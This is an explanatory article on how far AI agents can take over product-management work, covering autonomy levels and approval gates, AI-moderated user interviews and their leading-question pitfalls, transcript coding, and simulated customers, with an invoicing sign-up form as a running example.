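# AI agents as product managers: user interviews, experiments, roadmap proposals and human sign-off

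## What product managers do and what agents would take over

A product manager decides what a software team should build, for whom and in what order. Engineers write the code and designers draw the screens, while the product manager chooses which problem they work on and is responsible for whether solving it helped. According to a guide by the media and software company Every, the role began in the 1930s at the consumer-goods firm Procter & Gamble, which put one "Brand Man" in charge of each product. Hewlett-Packard's product managers later worked between customers and engineers, and internet start-ups added experiments on live users to the job late in the century.

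The product manager's job is loosely defined. O'Reilly's *The Practice of Product Management* includes anything the team needs done, from bringing breakfast to overworked colleagues to sitting through tense conversations with a senior executive. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a study of product managers at Microsoft, describes them as people who connect business goals, user needs and technical work, and who own a product from the first idea through delivery and revision.

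Software firms have started to hand some stages of product work to AI agents. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, without a person specifying each step. No published system yet combines user interviews, experiments and decisions about what to build in one loop that runs without people.

### The product loop

Product work is a cycle of learning from users, proposing a change, building it, testing it, and deciding whether to keep it.

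Suppose a small firm sells invoicing software with a free 14-day trial. Each week 1,000 people open the sign-up form, and 400 of them leave before finishing it. The firm's logs show that most of them leave at the page with the bank-card field, but not why they leave.

The product manager calls twelve of the people who left. Eight tell her they did not want to give card details before seeing the product. Two were only comparing prices, and two cannot remember. She concludes that the card field comes too early and puts off people who would otherwise have tried the software. This is already an interpretation, and the twelve who agreed to talk may differ from the hundreds who ignored her email.

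She uses the finding to propose taking the card field off the form and requesting the card on the last day of the trial. The sales staff want an export feature for one large customer, and the engineers want to replace an old database. All three proposals go on the roadmap, the firm's ordered plan of what it intends to build. Choosing the order is the hard part, because the large customer has to wait if the form goes first.

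Once the engineers have built the new form, the team runs an A/B test, an experiment that randomly shows users one of two versions and compares how they behave. Before it starts, the product manager chooses a primary metric, the single measure that decides whether the test succeeds. Hers is the share of people who finish the form. She also chooses a guardrail metric, a measure that the change must not worsen even if the primary metric improves. For this she uses the share of people opening the form who end up paying. Without it, the test could count as a success even if the extra people finishing the form never meant to buy anything.

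Over four weeks, 4,000 people open the form, 2,000 for each version. With the old form 1,200 finish (60%), and with the new one 1,360 (68%). Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that wide. The guardrail takes longer to measure because every trial runs for 14 days. When the last trials expire, 300 people from the old group are paying (15%) and 292 from the new group (14.6%). That difference is small, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a loss of about 2.6 percentage points to a gain of about 1.8.

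So the product manager can't decide from the numbers alone. A firm with money in the bank might risk some revenue to get many more people trying its software, but a firm that has to cover salaries in the spring might not. She keeps the new form, writes down her reasons and is accountable for the results.

### Four degrees of delegation

How much of this an agent takes over is partly a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and separates it from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. The paper sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan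 and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) gives a recent version based on who holds authority over the work. Four degrees of autonomy are enough for the product loop.

| Degree | In the sign-up case | What the product manager still does | Nearest user role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts | She hands over twelve interview transcripts and gets back a summary and a rough proposal | Picks the problem, corrects the draft, decides, organises the work | Operator or collaborator |
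| The agent proposes | The agent combs the logs and transcripts by itself, singles out the card field and recommends fixing it before the export feature | Accepts or rejects the recommendation; her team builds and tests | Consultant |
| The agent acts after approval | The agent builds the new form and prepares the A/B test, then waits for her approval to launch | Approves, changes or refuses at set points | Approver |
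| The agent acts and reports | The agent launches the test, reads the result, keeps the new form and sends her a summary | Reads the summary and reverses what she disagrees with | Observer |

The match with the five roles is loose. Drafting covers both the operator and the collaborator because either can take the work back at any moment, though a collaborator shares far more of it with the agent. At the other end, Feng and colleagues' observer can only watch a log and press an emergency off switch, whereas a product manager who reads a report can usually restore the old form the next day.

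Acting after approval requires an approval gate, a point where an agent must stop until a person approves, changes or rejects its proposal. Deciding where to put the gates is difficult because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need one.

A firm can give an agent more autonomy over some decisions than others. In *How to get through the product management bottleneck*, Andrew Ng says that review by a product manager does not scale when a system has to choose which ads or products to show on a huge number of pages. For a small number of critical decisions, such as which key features come first, he prefers a person who uses data to build a mental picture of the user and then decides quickly. By that reasoning, the firm could let an agent choose the wording of a button and report afterwards, but moving the card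 field would need a person's approval because it affects revenue.

In mid-2025, product managers used generative AI mostly to draft documents. Ulloa and colleagues sent their survey to 5,111 product managers in one Microsoft division between April and June of that year, and 885 answered. Among those who did not manage other people, 62% used generative AI daily or almost daily. In this group, 73% used it to draft or refine documents, 52% to summarise them, 22% for user research or data analysis, and 12% for prototypes and code. Microsoft sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them, so product managers at other firms probably used them less. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so these shares may well have changed.

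In more recent accounts by individuals, agents do more than draft. The guide from Every describes its author's work as the only person on a writing product called Spiral. Every morning at eight, an agent assembles a one-page report on usage, errors and performance, runs follow-up queries on anything odd and adds what it finds. Agents also write his tickets (the task descriptions engineers work from) and keep their status up to date. Yan, a product manager at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes similar habits in *Product development in the agentic era*. One agent queries internal databases for patterns in how customers adopt a product, and another gathers developers' opinions from a list of websites. Both writers are promoting tools that their own companies make, and neither gives a measured result. Both also talk to users themselves instead of delegating this to agents.

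### Why the idea is live now

Coding agents have made software faster to build. Atlassian's *How Cursor is navigating the new shape of product craft* describes how product teams can now assign a task in Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, directly to an agent from the coding-tool company Cursor. The agent then starts work on it in the cloud. One product manager whom Ulloa and colleagues surveyed went from a research paper to a working prototype in under two hours, and estimated that the job would have taken one or two days without AI.

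If agents reduce engineering time but not the time spent deciding what to build, deciding becomes a larger share of the work. Suppose the sign-up change took three days of interviews and deliberation and seven days of engineering. Deciding was then 30% of the effort. If an agent cuts the engineering to half a day, deciding still takes three days but makes up 86% of the effort. The guide from Every reports a shift of about that size, from 20% planning and 80% execution to the reverse, but this is one colleague's impression, not a measurement. Faster engineering does not shorten every step. The A/B test still needs four weeks of visitors and a 14-day trial.

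Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches young companies, put a "Cursor for Product Managers" first on its Spring 2026 list of ideas it would like founders to pursue (Dominguez, 2026, *70 startup ideas YC wants you to build*). Andrew Miklas, the partner behind the request, argued that tools such as Cursor have changed how engineers write software, but that writing code is only part of making a product, and the most important part is working out what to build (Sherry, *Y Combinator Just Released Its Latest Startup Wishlist*). He imagined a system where a founder or product manager would upload customer interviews and usage data, ask "what should we build next?", and get proposed changes to the product's screens, data model and workflows.

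Miklas spoke of the full process of product discovery, but his sketch covers only the middle of the loop. The system starts after people have held the interviews, and it only makes proposals. In Sherry's account, it runs no experiments. The request is evidence that one investor wanted to fund such a system, but not that one works. Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups* now has a Winter 2027 list, which leans toward hardware, infrastructure and finance and has no entry on product management.

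The other reason is that agents can complete much longer tasks than they could a year or two ago. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models' abilities were still improving rapidly and were getting harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, measured in August 2025, a time horizon of a little over two hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

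A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes to do it. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Succeeding "half the time" is an average across tasks. METR reports that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Building a new sign-up form resembles the time-horizon tasks METR uses to measure agents, but choosing the form over the export feature does not. METR's tasks are mostly software work with full instructions and clear criteria for success, and the people it timed for comparison had about as much background knowledge as a new hire or freelancer. A product manager draws on months of conversations to make her choice, and no program can score it.

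METR also tried models on work that calls for judgment, including designing new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the models' designs useful, though they rated newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. None of this tests product decisions directly, and whether agents can choose well what to build is still disputed.

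### What a full loop would require

For an agent to handle the sign-up case from the first interview to the final decision, the firm would have to give it access to users, a trustworthy record of results, permission to change the product and a stated goal, and make someone accountable.

Access to users comes first because the logs showed which page people left on but not why, so an agent limited to usage data could only have guessed at the cause. It needs a way to reach people who abandoned the form, and they have to be willing to answer. The author at Every has automated his usage reports but still gathers evidence from users themselves through email and 15-minute calls because, he says, they never stop surprising him.

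The record of results has to cover what the team tried before, including failures, or the agent may propose a failed idea again. Every keeps each report in a folder as a record of the product's history, and the agent compares new figures with old ones. This works only if the product logs the right events. If the same agent proposes a change, tests it and writes up the outcome, it is grading its own work, so it should be able to read the underlying data but not edit them.

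An agent's permissions are separate from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues call what an agent's tools allow it to do its agency, and they note that an agent with few tools can still run unsupervised for long stretches. For example, an agent that can only read analytics might work all night without changing anything. To make, test and release changes itself, it needs write access to the code, the system that assigns users to versions and the release process. Access that lets it move a card field might also let it change a price.

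Goals are harder to write down than they sound. An agent given the goal "more completed sign-ups" would be rewarded for admitting anybody. The sign-up team needed a primary metric and a guardrail metric. It also turned out to need a view on how much possible revenue loss was tolerable, which it had never written down. In Every's method, an agent interviews the product manager about the problem, the intended users and the measure of success, and presses for detail when an answer is vague. The answers go into a strategy file that Every's other planning agents use, with an optional list of tempting things the team has decided not to do.

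The product managers at Microsoft were least willing to give up accountability. One had handed a newsletter to AI and told Ulloa and colleagues that "it's now responsible but I am still accountable", since it went out under the product manager's name and any mistake would count against them. Another held that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". These product managers have their own jobs at stake, but their practical point holds for the sign-up form. If the 292 paying customers turn out to be the start of a decline, somebody at the firm has to explain why the new form stayed, and that person needs to have had the power to remove it.

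## How AI agents interview users

An AI interviewer could have made the product manager's twelve calls in the sign-up case. It is a language model that interviews people one-on-one, by text or voice, and bases its follow-up questions on their answers. Its main attraction is that it can interview hundreds of people in the time a researcher needs for a dozen. An article in Harvard Business Review gives examples from companies including Microsoft and Unilever, and describes the method as a complement to interviews by people.

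### From research question to report

AI interviews are usually semi-structured, which means that everyone gets the same main questions but the follow-ups differ. For the sign-up case, a firm might divide the work like this:

| Step | What the agent decides | What a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Suggests clearer wording | Chooses the question, and knows which decision depends on the answer |
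| Interview guide | Drafts main questions and sample follow-ups | Removes leading questions and tries the guide out |
| Recruitment | Picks people from the logs who left the form last week, and invites them | Looks at who is missing from the list and who ignored the invitation |
| Consent | Shows the notice and records the reply | Approves the wording |
| Live conversation | Chooses each follow-up, when to move on and when to stop | Usually nothing until the interview is over |
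| Transcript | Turns speech into text | Compares a few transcripts with the recordings |
| Coding into themes | Proposes themes and assigns passages to them | Codes a sample without seeing the agent's labels |
| Report | Writes the findings and picks quotations | Opens the quotations in context and decides what the findings mean |

Tools differ in how much they leave to the agent. Some need a detailed guide, while others start from a research goal and help shape the study, according to Forrester's *AI-Moderated Interviews Expand How Teams Conduct Customer Research*. In *Between Surveys and Depth* (Haenlein, 2026), David Ranftler, co-founder of the German interview-software company xelper, describes the division of work as an "AI smiling curve", in which people do most of the work at the beginning and the end and the AI does most of it in between.

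*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system in which the agent decides how far to explore each topic but not which topics to cover. The researcher writes the main questions and can require the system to ask them word for word, so that answers from different people are comparable. Before each main question, one AI component checks whether the person has already answered it. If so, a second component rewords the question to take account of what the person said. A third writes follow-up questions, using the conversation so far and any examples in the interview guide. The system also runs yes-or-no checks on whether the person has refused to answer and whether it has asked enough follow-ups.

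The researcher can rehearse the interview with scripted answers or simulated users, which are AI models told to answer as customers would. Rehearsing with real people reveals different faults. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, learned from test participants that their voice interviewer was interrupting people who were still thinking. Research assistants also played difficult respondents who talked nonsense or tried to sabotage the interview. When OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the study, the team tried it with the instructions they had written for GPT-4o. GPT-5 went off topic and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so the team went back to GPT-4o. A firm needs to repeat its tests whenever it or its supplier changes the model.

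Participants need to know that they are talking to an AI and what will happen to their answers, whether or not the law requires telling them. Paul Wesendonk, xelper's other founder, told Haenlein that he once built an avatar of himself to interview party guests, and some of them thought they were chatting with him. The notice may also have to cover more than the conversation. Anthropic tells interview participants that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and may share responses with outside researchers or journalists, depending on what they agree to.

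The agent interviews in a repeating cycle. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), which used five AI interviewers with 450 people, the question appears on the screen, the person speaks, software transcribes the answer and the model writes the next question. This continues until the model ends the interview or 30 minutes have passed. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* that researchers using most such systems can shape an interview only through the instructions they write beforehand, and cannot step in when it goes wrong.

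To keep a person in the conversation, firms can have the AI suggest follow-up questions and a human interviewer ask them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Power of AI in Qualitative Research*, tried this with 17 people who had interviewing experience, and recommend using AI to complement the interviewer's judgment. Because each interview still needs a human interviewer, firms lose the high volume of interviews that attracts them to AI interviewing.

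### Anthropic Interviewer

The best-documented example from a software company is Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude set up to conduct interviews. Anthropic (2025) published the tool's first test in December. The tool interviewed 1,250 professionals, of whom 1,000 came from a general mix of occupations, 125 were scientists and 125 worked in creative fields. Anthropic found them through crowdworking platforms, where people take small paid tasks online, and required each to have another main job.

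Anthropic's researchers set the research goals and wrote instructions that included their hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing. Claude used these to draft the questions and the order of the conversation, which the researchers reviewed and edited. Claude then ran the interviews by itself, in text, for 10 to 15 minutes each. For the analysis, a researcher worked with Claude, which used the interview plan and transcripts to answer the research questions with illustrative quotations. A separate AI tool grouped the transcripts into themes and counted how many people raised each.

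Some of the results would be useful to a product team. Trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the interviews with scientists, and 91% of the scientists wanted more help from AI in their research. They mostly used it for writing, coding and reading the literature, but many wanted it to propose hypotheses. A company could explore that direction, but it would still need to find out which feature to build and whether anyone would use it.

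On a seven-point scale, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interviews at five or higher, and 49.6% gave the top mark. About 97% gave five or higher for how well the conversation captured their thoughts, and 99% would recommend the format. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how a human interviewer or a good questionnaire would have scored with the same people. The ratings also don't show whether participants' answers were accurate.

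Anthropic lists several limits to the study. Crowdworkers may be more experienced with AI, or more positive about it, than other workers. The participants knew that an AI was asking them about AI, which may have changed what they said. Text interviews miss tone of voice and facial expression. The sample was mostly Western, the interviews covered a single point in time, and people's accounts of their own work may differ from what they do. Anthropic also acknowledges that other researchers might interpret the same transcripts differently, and that it can't establish from the study whether AI caused the gains people reported. It published the transcripts, so outsiders can check its interpretation.

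Anthropic later ran a much larger study. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes set questions with follow-ups adapted to the answers. Claude-based classifiers then sorted each conversation by what the person wanted, feared and did for a living. No human team could have read all the interviews in a reasonable time, so most of the findings depend on the classifiers.

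In this study, many people began by saying they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them, some who had wanted to automate their email said they wanted more time with their families. A product manager would find such follow-ups useful, but asking about the hope behind a wish presumes that there is one, and people can easily supply a respectable reason when asked. Anthropic also cautions that its participants were active users who already found Claude worth using, and that the interview asked about hopes before fears.

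Anthropic does not currently offer the tool with its commercial products, so a firm that wants to interview its own users this way has to build something similar or buy it from a company like xelper. xelper's founders told Haenlein about a client project, similar to the sign-up case, with more than 700 interviews about why people abandoned an online process. They also said that some research agencies had cut their reporting time by 50% to 80%. These are the company's own claims, with no account of how the savings were measured or what the client changed afterwards.

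### Comparisons with surveys and human interviewers

Whether an AI interviewer is good depends partly on what it replaces. Many firms would otherwise send a questionnaire, and the evidence on that comparison is fairly strong. For *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Kennedy, Litman and colleagues randomly assigned 2,243 US adults to five groups and asked for their views on immigration and tariffs (summarised in Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, 2025). Some groups talked to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions, and others filled in a survey with closed questions or one general open question.

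People who talked to the chatbot wrote more than twice as many words and gave more reasons for their views, an extra 0.75 on immigration and 0.63 on tariffs. The median time rose from about 6 minutes to 14, but satisfaction fell by only 0.06 on a seven-point scale. Participants' opinions were slightly more polarised when the researchers asked for them again later. The shifts were tiny, but they matter for product research because asking a mildly annoyed customer to justify the annoyance may make that customer more annoyed.

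Wuttke and colleagues had German participants take an AI interview about migration policy and then a conventional survey on the same subject. Those who finished rated the interview as more engaging and said it captured their views better. Even so, many said they would prefer the survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typed answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. Spoken interviews averaged 609 words and typed ones 300, but people overwhelmingly chose to type when given the choice.

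These ratings cover only 571 of the 1,039 participants the researchers assigned. About a quarter were lost because participants had to copy an identification number by hand and the records did not match, which a better form would prevent. Many of the others missing from the ratings gave up, most often when speaking was the only option. A firm that looked only at completed interviews would conclude that its customers were happy with voice.

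The comparison with human interviewers rests on much smaller samples. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to be interviewed by text, by either a person or an AI, about times they had needed help with their studies. The two human interviewers were trained but not experts. The 41 interviews took about the same time in both groups, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected roughly 65% more text. Coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale and found no clear difference, but with so few participants the experiment could have missed a gap of up to three-quarters of a point. Only students in the AI group skipped questions.

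Guven and colleagues also threw out all four AI interviews from the first day because the system repeated its questions and, in one case, produced long irrelevant passages. The system ran on a small model that was already old by 2026, so a current one might well do better. The result still suggests that a cheap system can match a trained student on a familiar subject, at least when the questions are fixed and the interview is in text.

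Experienced interviewers seem to get more from participants than AI does. Autumn McDonald and colleagues, writing in the market-research magazine Quirk's, compared AI and human moderators in 34 online interviews about trust in brands with Black and Latino adults in the United States, some of them Spanish-speaking. Two commercial AI systems conducted some of the interviews and five trained social scientists conducted the rest, all using the same guide and a 20-minute limit.

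The AI moderators often took a pause as the end of an answer and moved on, and they sometimes ignored requests to repeat something. Participants looked away, rolled their eyes or multitasked, and a few asked to stop. Human moderators drew out more detailed answers and personal stories. One strength of the study is that the analyst who coded the transcripts did not know it was a comparison. However, the sample was small, and the authors run a research consultancy that employs human interviewers. They also had no group of white participants, so they can't tell how much of the problem was particular to these communities, though a system that interrupts people would probably annoy anyone.

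Nielsen Norman Group, a user research consultancy, tested two AI interviewing products, Marvin and UserFlix, with 10 participants in 8 countries and published the results in January 2026. thehuman2ai's *AI-moderated interviews in UX research* (2026) summarizes the test and says the AI interviewers suited product feedback, participant screening, interviews in several languages and structured studies where consistency mattered most, but could not change course when someone said something unexpected. According to thehuman2ai's *NN/g publishes AI interviewer study results* (2026), the participants were research professionals. They would notice clumsy interviewing sooner than most customers, but they poorly represent people who have never thought about how an interview works.

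Zhang, Kim and colleagues offer a reason for the lack of depth. They coded all 428 turns that a voice interviewer took in conversations with 15 students, and found that only 4.9% asked for an example or more detail, while 27% were simple acknowledgments. The researchers instructed the system to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns with questions included several, and participants often answered the first and forgot the rest. The model dated from June 2025 and the researchers deliberately kept its instructions simple, so a newer model with more carefully written instructions should do better.

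In the sign-up case, an agent is a reasonable choice for asking several hundred people a question the team already understands, such as which page put them off. If the team has no idea why people leave, a skilled human interviewer is more likely to find out. These studies measured the length, detail and pleasantness of the conversations. None tested whether a team that used AI interviews went on to build a better product.

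### How a follow-up question can create a need

A poor follow-up question can lead an agent to record a need the customer doesn't have. Suppose the agent asks the owner of a small joinery firm why he left the sign-up form. He replies that he closed it when he reached the card page. The agent answers, "That's really useful. Was it frustrating to be asked for a card, and would paying with PayPal have made it easier?" He says yes, he supposes PayPal would be easier. The agent records that he wants PayPal, and the report lists this as a customer request.

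The agent's reply suggested a feeling the user had not mentioned and then a solution he had not thought of. It also asked two questions at once, so his "yes" could answer either. Agreeing was the quickest way to finish the interview and had no downside for him. The praise at the start may also have influenced him, because it suggested which kind of answer would get approval. Zhang, Kim and colleagues noticed that their system's acknowledgments often included this kind of evaluation.

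A better follow-up would be "What were you doing when you got to that page?" He says he was trying to find out what the software would cost for himself and his bookkeeper. When the agent asks what he did next, he says he went back to the search results and opened a competitor's site, which had a price list. He has now described events instead of agreeing with a guess, and the team has learned that his problem was a missing price. PayPal would not have solved it, and moving the card field might not have either.

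Human interviewers also ask leading questions, but they vary from one interview to the next, whereas an agent with a fault in its instructions may repeat it in every conversation. If it asked 200 people the PayPal question and 120 agreed, 60% of departing customers would appear to want PayPal, and the large sample would make the figure look solid. Sellers of these systems count consistency as an advantage, but it makes this kind of error harder to see. A simple precaution is to count separately the people who raised a need before the interviewer mentioned it, which in this example might be three.

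### Who answers, and how well they know themselves

Even a neutral question can get a misleading answer, because people are poor judges of what they do and worse at predicting what they will do. In Anthropic's first test, 65% of participants described their use of AI mainly as collaboration, and 35% said it mostly did tasks for them. Anthropic's earlier analysis of actual Claude conversations found collaboration in 47% and automation in 49%. The difference doesn't prove that the participants were wrong, because the two studies covered different people and counted different things, and people may refine Claude's work after the chat ends. But Anthropic lists wishful or flattering self-description as a possible cause.

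The sign-up case has the same problem. Eight of the twelve people the product manager called blamed the card field. If two-thirds of everyone who left had done so for that reason, removing the field would have raised the completion rate from 60% to about 87%. In the A/B test it rose to 68%, so the change kept only one in five of those who would otherwise have left. The people who blamed the card field may have been sincere, but they were asked weeks later why they had closed a web page, and they gave the most sensible reason they could think of. Interviews are useful for finding possible causes, but a test is needed to measure how much each one matters.

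People who agree to an interview also differ from those who don't. McDonald and colleagues warn that people who distrust AI may refuse an AI interviewer or take part half-heartedly, which would leave a firm with the opinions of its most technology-friendly customers. Ranftler told Haenlein that people over about 70 may struggle with the software. Doing more interviews does not correct for this. If the people who left the form because they did not trust the company also ignore its invitation, 700 interviews will miss them just as twelve did. The team can at least use whatever data its logs hold to compare those who answered with those who did not, and have a person phone some of the people who never replied.

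Some respondents submit a chatbot's answers instead of their own. Research firms keep panels of people who are paid to take part in studies, and a panel member can paste each question into a chatbot. Guven and colleagues call this a growing problem on online platforms and held their interviews on campus partly to avoid it. Anthropic's first test, the Ohio State experiment and the German study all recruited participants online.

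The usual signs of a good answer don't protect against participants who reply with a chatbot, even in a long interview. A chatbot's reply is on topic, detailed and polite, so a system that scores answers for richness could rank it above a real customer's hurried reply. If the interviewer is also an AI, the firm may end up paying for an interview between two models.

Inviting people from the firm's own logs removes most of the risk, because the logs show that each of them opened the form. A firm that wants to interview people who have never visited its site has no such list. It can hide what it is looking for by asking which of ten tasks someone did last month, instead of asking whether they send invoices. It can also ask to see an invoice with the details blacked out, or hold some interviews by video. Each check also puts off some honest people.

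### From transcripts to findings

Coding means attaching labels to passages so that someone can count and compare them. "I didn't want to type in my card number" might be labeled "card too early" or "distrust of the company", and the two labels would lead to different changes. People also disagree on judgments like these. When Guven and colleagues had two people score the same answers for specificity, the scores matched exactly only 53% of the time, though 94% were within a point of each other. *MimiTalk* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of human and AI analysis in which the AI reached 71% "thematic consistency". That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would have agreed on the same transcripts.

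Wuttke and colleagues used AI to code the interviews with more supervision. A model divided them into about 16,000 short units and gave each a provisional topic and argument type. Trained researchers then checked these labels against written definitions, and the team measured how well the coders agreed. A product team could do the same with a sample of perhaps fifty passages. A person should label the passages before seeing the agent's labels, because people easily accept a plausible label they have already seen.

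Counting themes can also mislead when the interview did not ask everyone the same questions. If 30% of people in an open interview mention price, the other 70% may care about it just as much but not have brought it up. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), 42% of participants gave no clear indication of how AI had affected their productivity. Claude also inferred people's occupations and career stages from passing remarks, and Anthropic warns that some of these inferences could be wrong.

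Summaries add errors of their own. A language model generates a summary word by word and does not copy from the transcript unless the software makes it do so, so it can merge two people's remarks into one quotation or turn a hesitant "I suppose so" into a firm request. A summary of the twelve sign-up calls could also easily omit the two people who were only comparing prices, although they are the only sign that the card field was not everyone's problem. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that AI summaries may omit, reorganise or alter details. In that study, the form asked participants to paste in the interview "transcript", but the AI had given them a structured summary. A team can make the same mistake and file summaries as records of what people said.

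The usual remedy is to link each finding to the passages behind it. xelper says users can trace every output on its platform to the original quotation. These links make some errors easy to catch. Software can search the transcript for a quotation's exact words and reject the quotation if they do not appear. A product manager who opens the link behind "customers want PayPal" will see the agent's question above the answer and will probably delete the finding. She can also check how many people a claim about "many users" is based on.

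Links are less useful for finding what the agent left out. They lead from a finding to the passages that support it, so readers won't see the price-comparers unless someone asks the agent for passages that contradict each finding or reads a few whole transcripts picked at random. Links also can't show that a respondent was honest, typical or human, or that the transcript is accurate. Wuttke and colleagues stored no audio from their voice interviews, which protects participants' privacy but means that nobody can check whether the software misheard a word.

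## Simulated users and what they can replace

Most of the people who abandoned the sign-up form ignored the product manager's email. A firm that can't find enough people to interview can use simulated users instead. The product manager could describe a small-business owner to a model and ask why he might leave at the card page. She could also give an agent a browser, tell it to start a free trial and record where it gets stuck. The agent uses the actual form, while the model relies on its training data and a description of the form.

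### Models that answer for a customer

The simplest simulated respondent is based on a line of demographics, such as the age, sex and income of an imaginary customer. A digital twin is built from a large amount of data about one real person and is meant to predict that person's answers, so researchers can check it by asking the person the same questions.

The best results so far come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which the team has since updated with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. The model then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered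 the same questions again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice.

| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving the model demographics made it about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer, and short self-descriptions written by the participants helped less. This suggests that product teams gain little by simulating customers from a one-paragraph persona. With interviews and surveys, the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching participants' own consistency. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy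 fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The extra data did not help when the participants played economic games for real money. The simulations predicted their choices no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Paying for invoicing software is not much like playing a laboratory game, but both are decisions about money, so the result is a reason to doubt that a simulation that predicts someone's opinions well can also predict what they will buy.

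Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* and were much less impressed. They used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, and invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics including privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods. They then compared each person's answers with their twin's.

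The accuracy score measures closeness, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%, compared with 73.4% for a model given no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was about 0.20, so the twins were only slightly useful for predicting who would score higher than whom. The model with no personal data did worse, with a correlation of 0.08.

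Group averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly as accurate as an average from ten real people. The product manager in the sign-up case called a similar number, twelve. Adding more twins would not help much, because most of the error comes from the model, not the sample size.

The two sets of results are hard to compare. Park's team counted exact matches on familiar attitude questions, and the interviews had covered some of the same topics. Peng's team asked about new situations. Park's team also used a newer model, which may explain part of the difference, but Peng's team tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better. The Peng study is more relevant to product teams because they usually ask about something that doesn't exist yet.

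### Right about the average, wrong about the people

Suppose the invoicing firm asks 100 customers to rate a new feature from 1 to 10. Half of them say 2 and half say 8, so the average is 5. If all 100 simulated customers say 5, the average is right but every individual answer is wrong by three points. On Peng and colleagues' measure, the simulation would still score 67%. The firm would conclude that everyone is lukewarm and drop a feature that half its customers like a lot.

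Real simulations err in this direction. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. A likely reason is that a model defaults to a typical answer when the personal data don't settle the question. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented. In Park and colleagues' study, which used interviews and surveys, the simulated answers were closer to those of the people represented, but their spread was still only 87% of the spread among people.

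*Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) used profiles of 522 real people to simulate an experiment in which customers choose their own price. The models produced reasonable tendencies for groups, but their accuracy for individuals was below 5%.

New products add a different problem, since nobody has written about them yet. A model can do well on a familiar question because its training data contain the answer. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. They also showed more knowledge of fees and surcharges than real people do, and less concern about algorithmic hiring and targeted advertising. If a firm tested a confusing price page on such twins, their answers would probably not reveal the confusion.

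Simulated customers can respond to prices differently from real ones. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) revisits an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which 1,000 people said whether they would buy 40 household goods at random prices. Fewer said they would buy as prices rose. The small model GPT-4o-mini, given the same goods and prices, failed to reproduce that demand curve. The model is old, and a current one may well do better, but a firm would have to check this before using simulated customers to set a price.

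### Forecasting the result of a test

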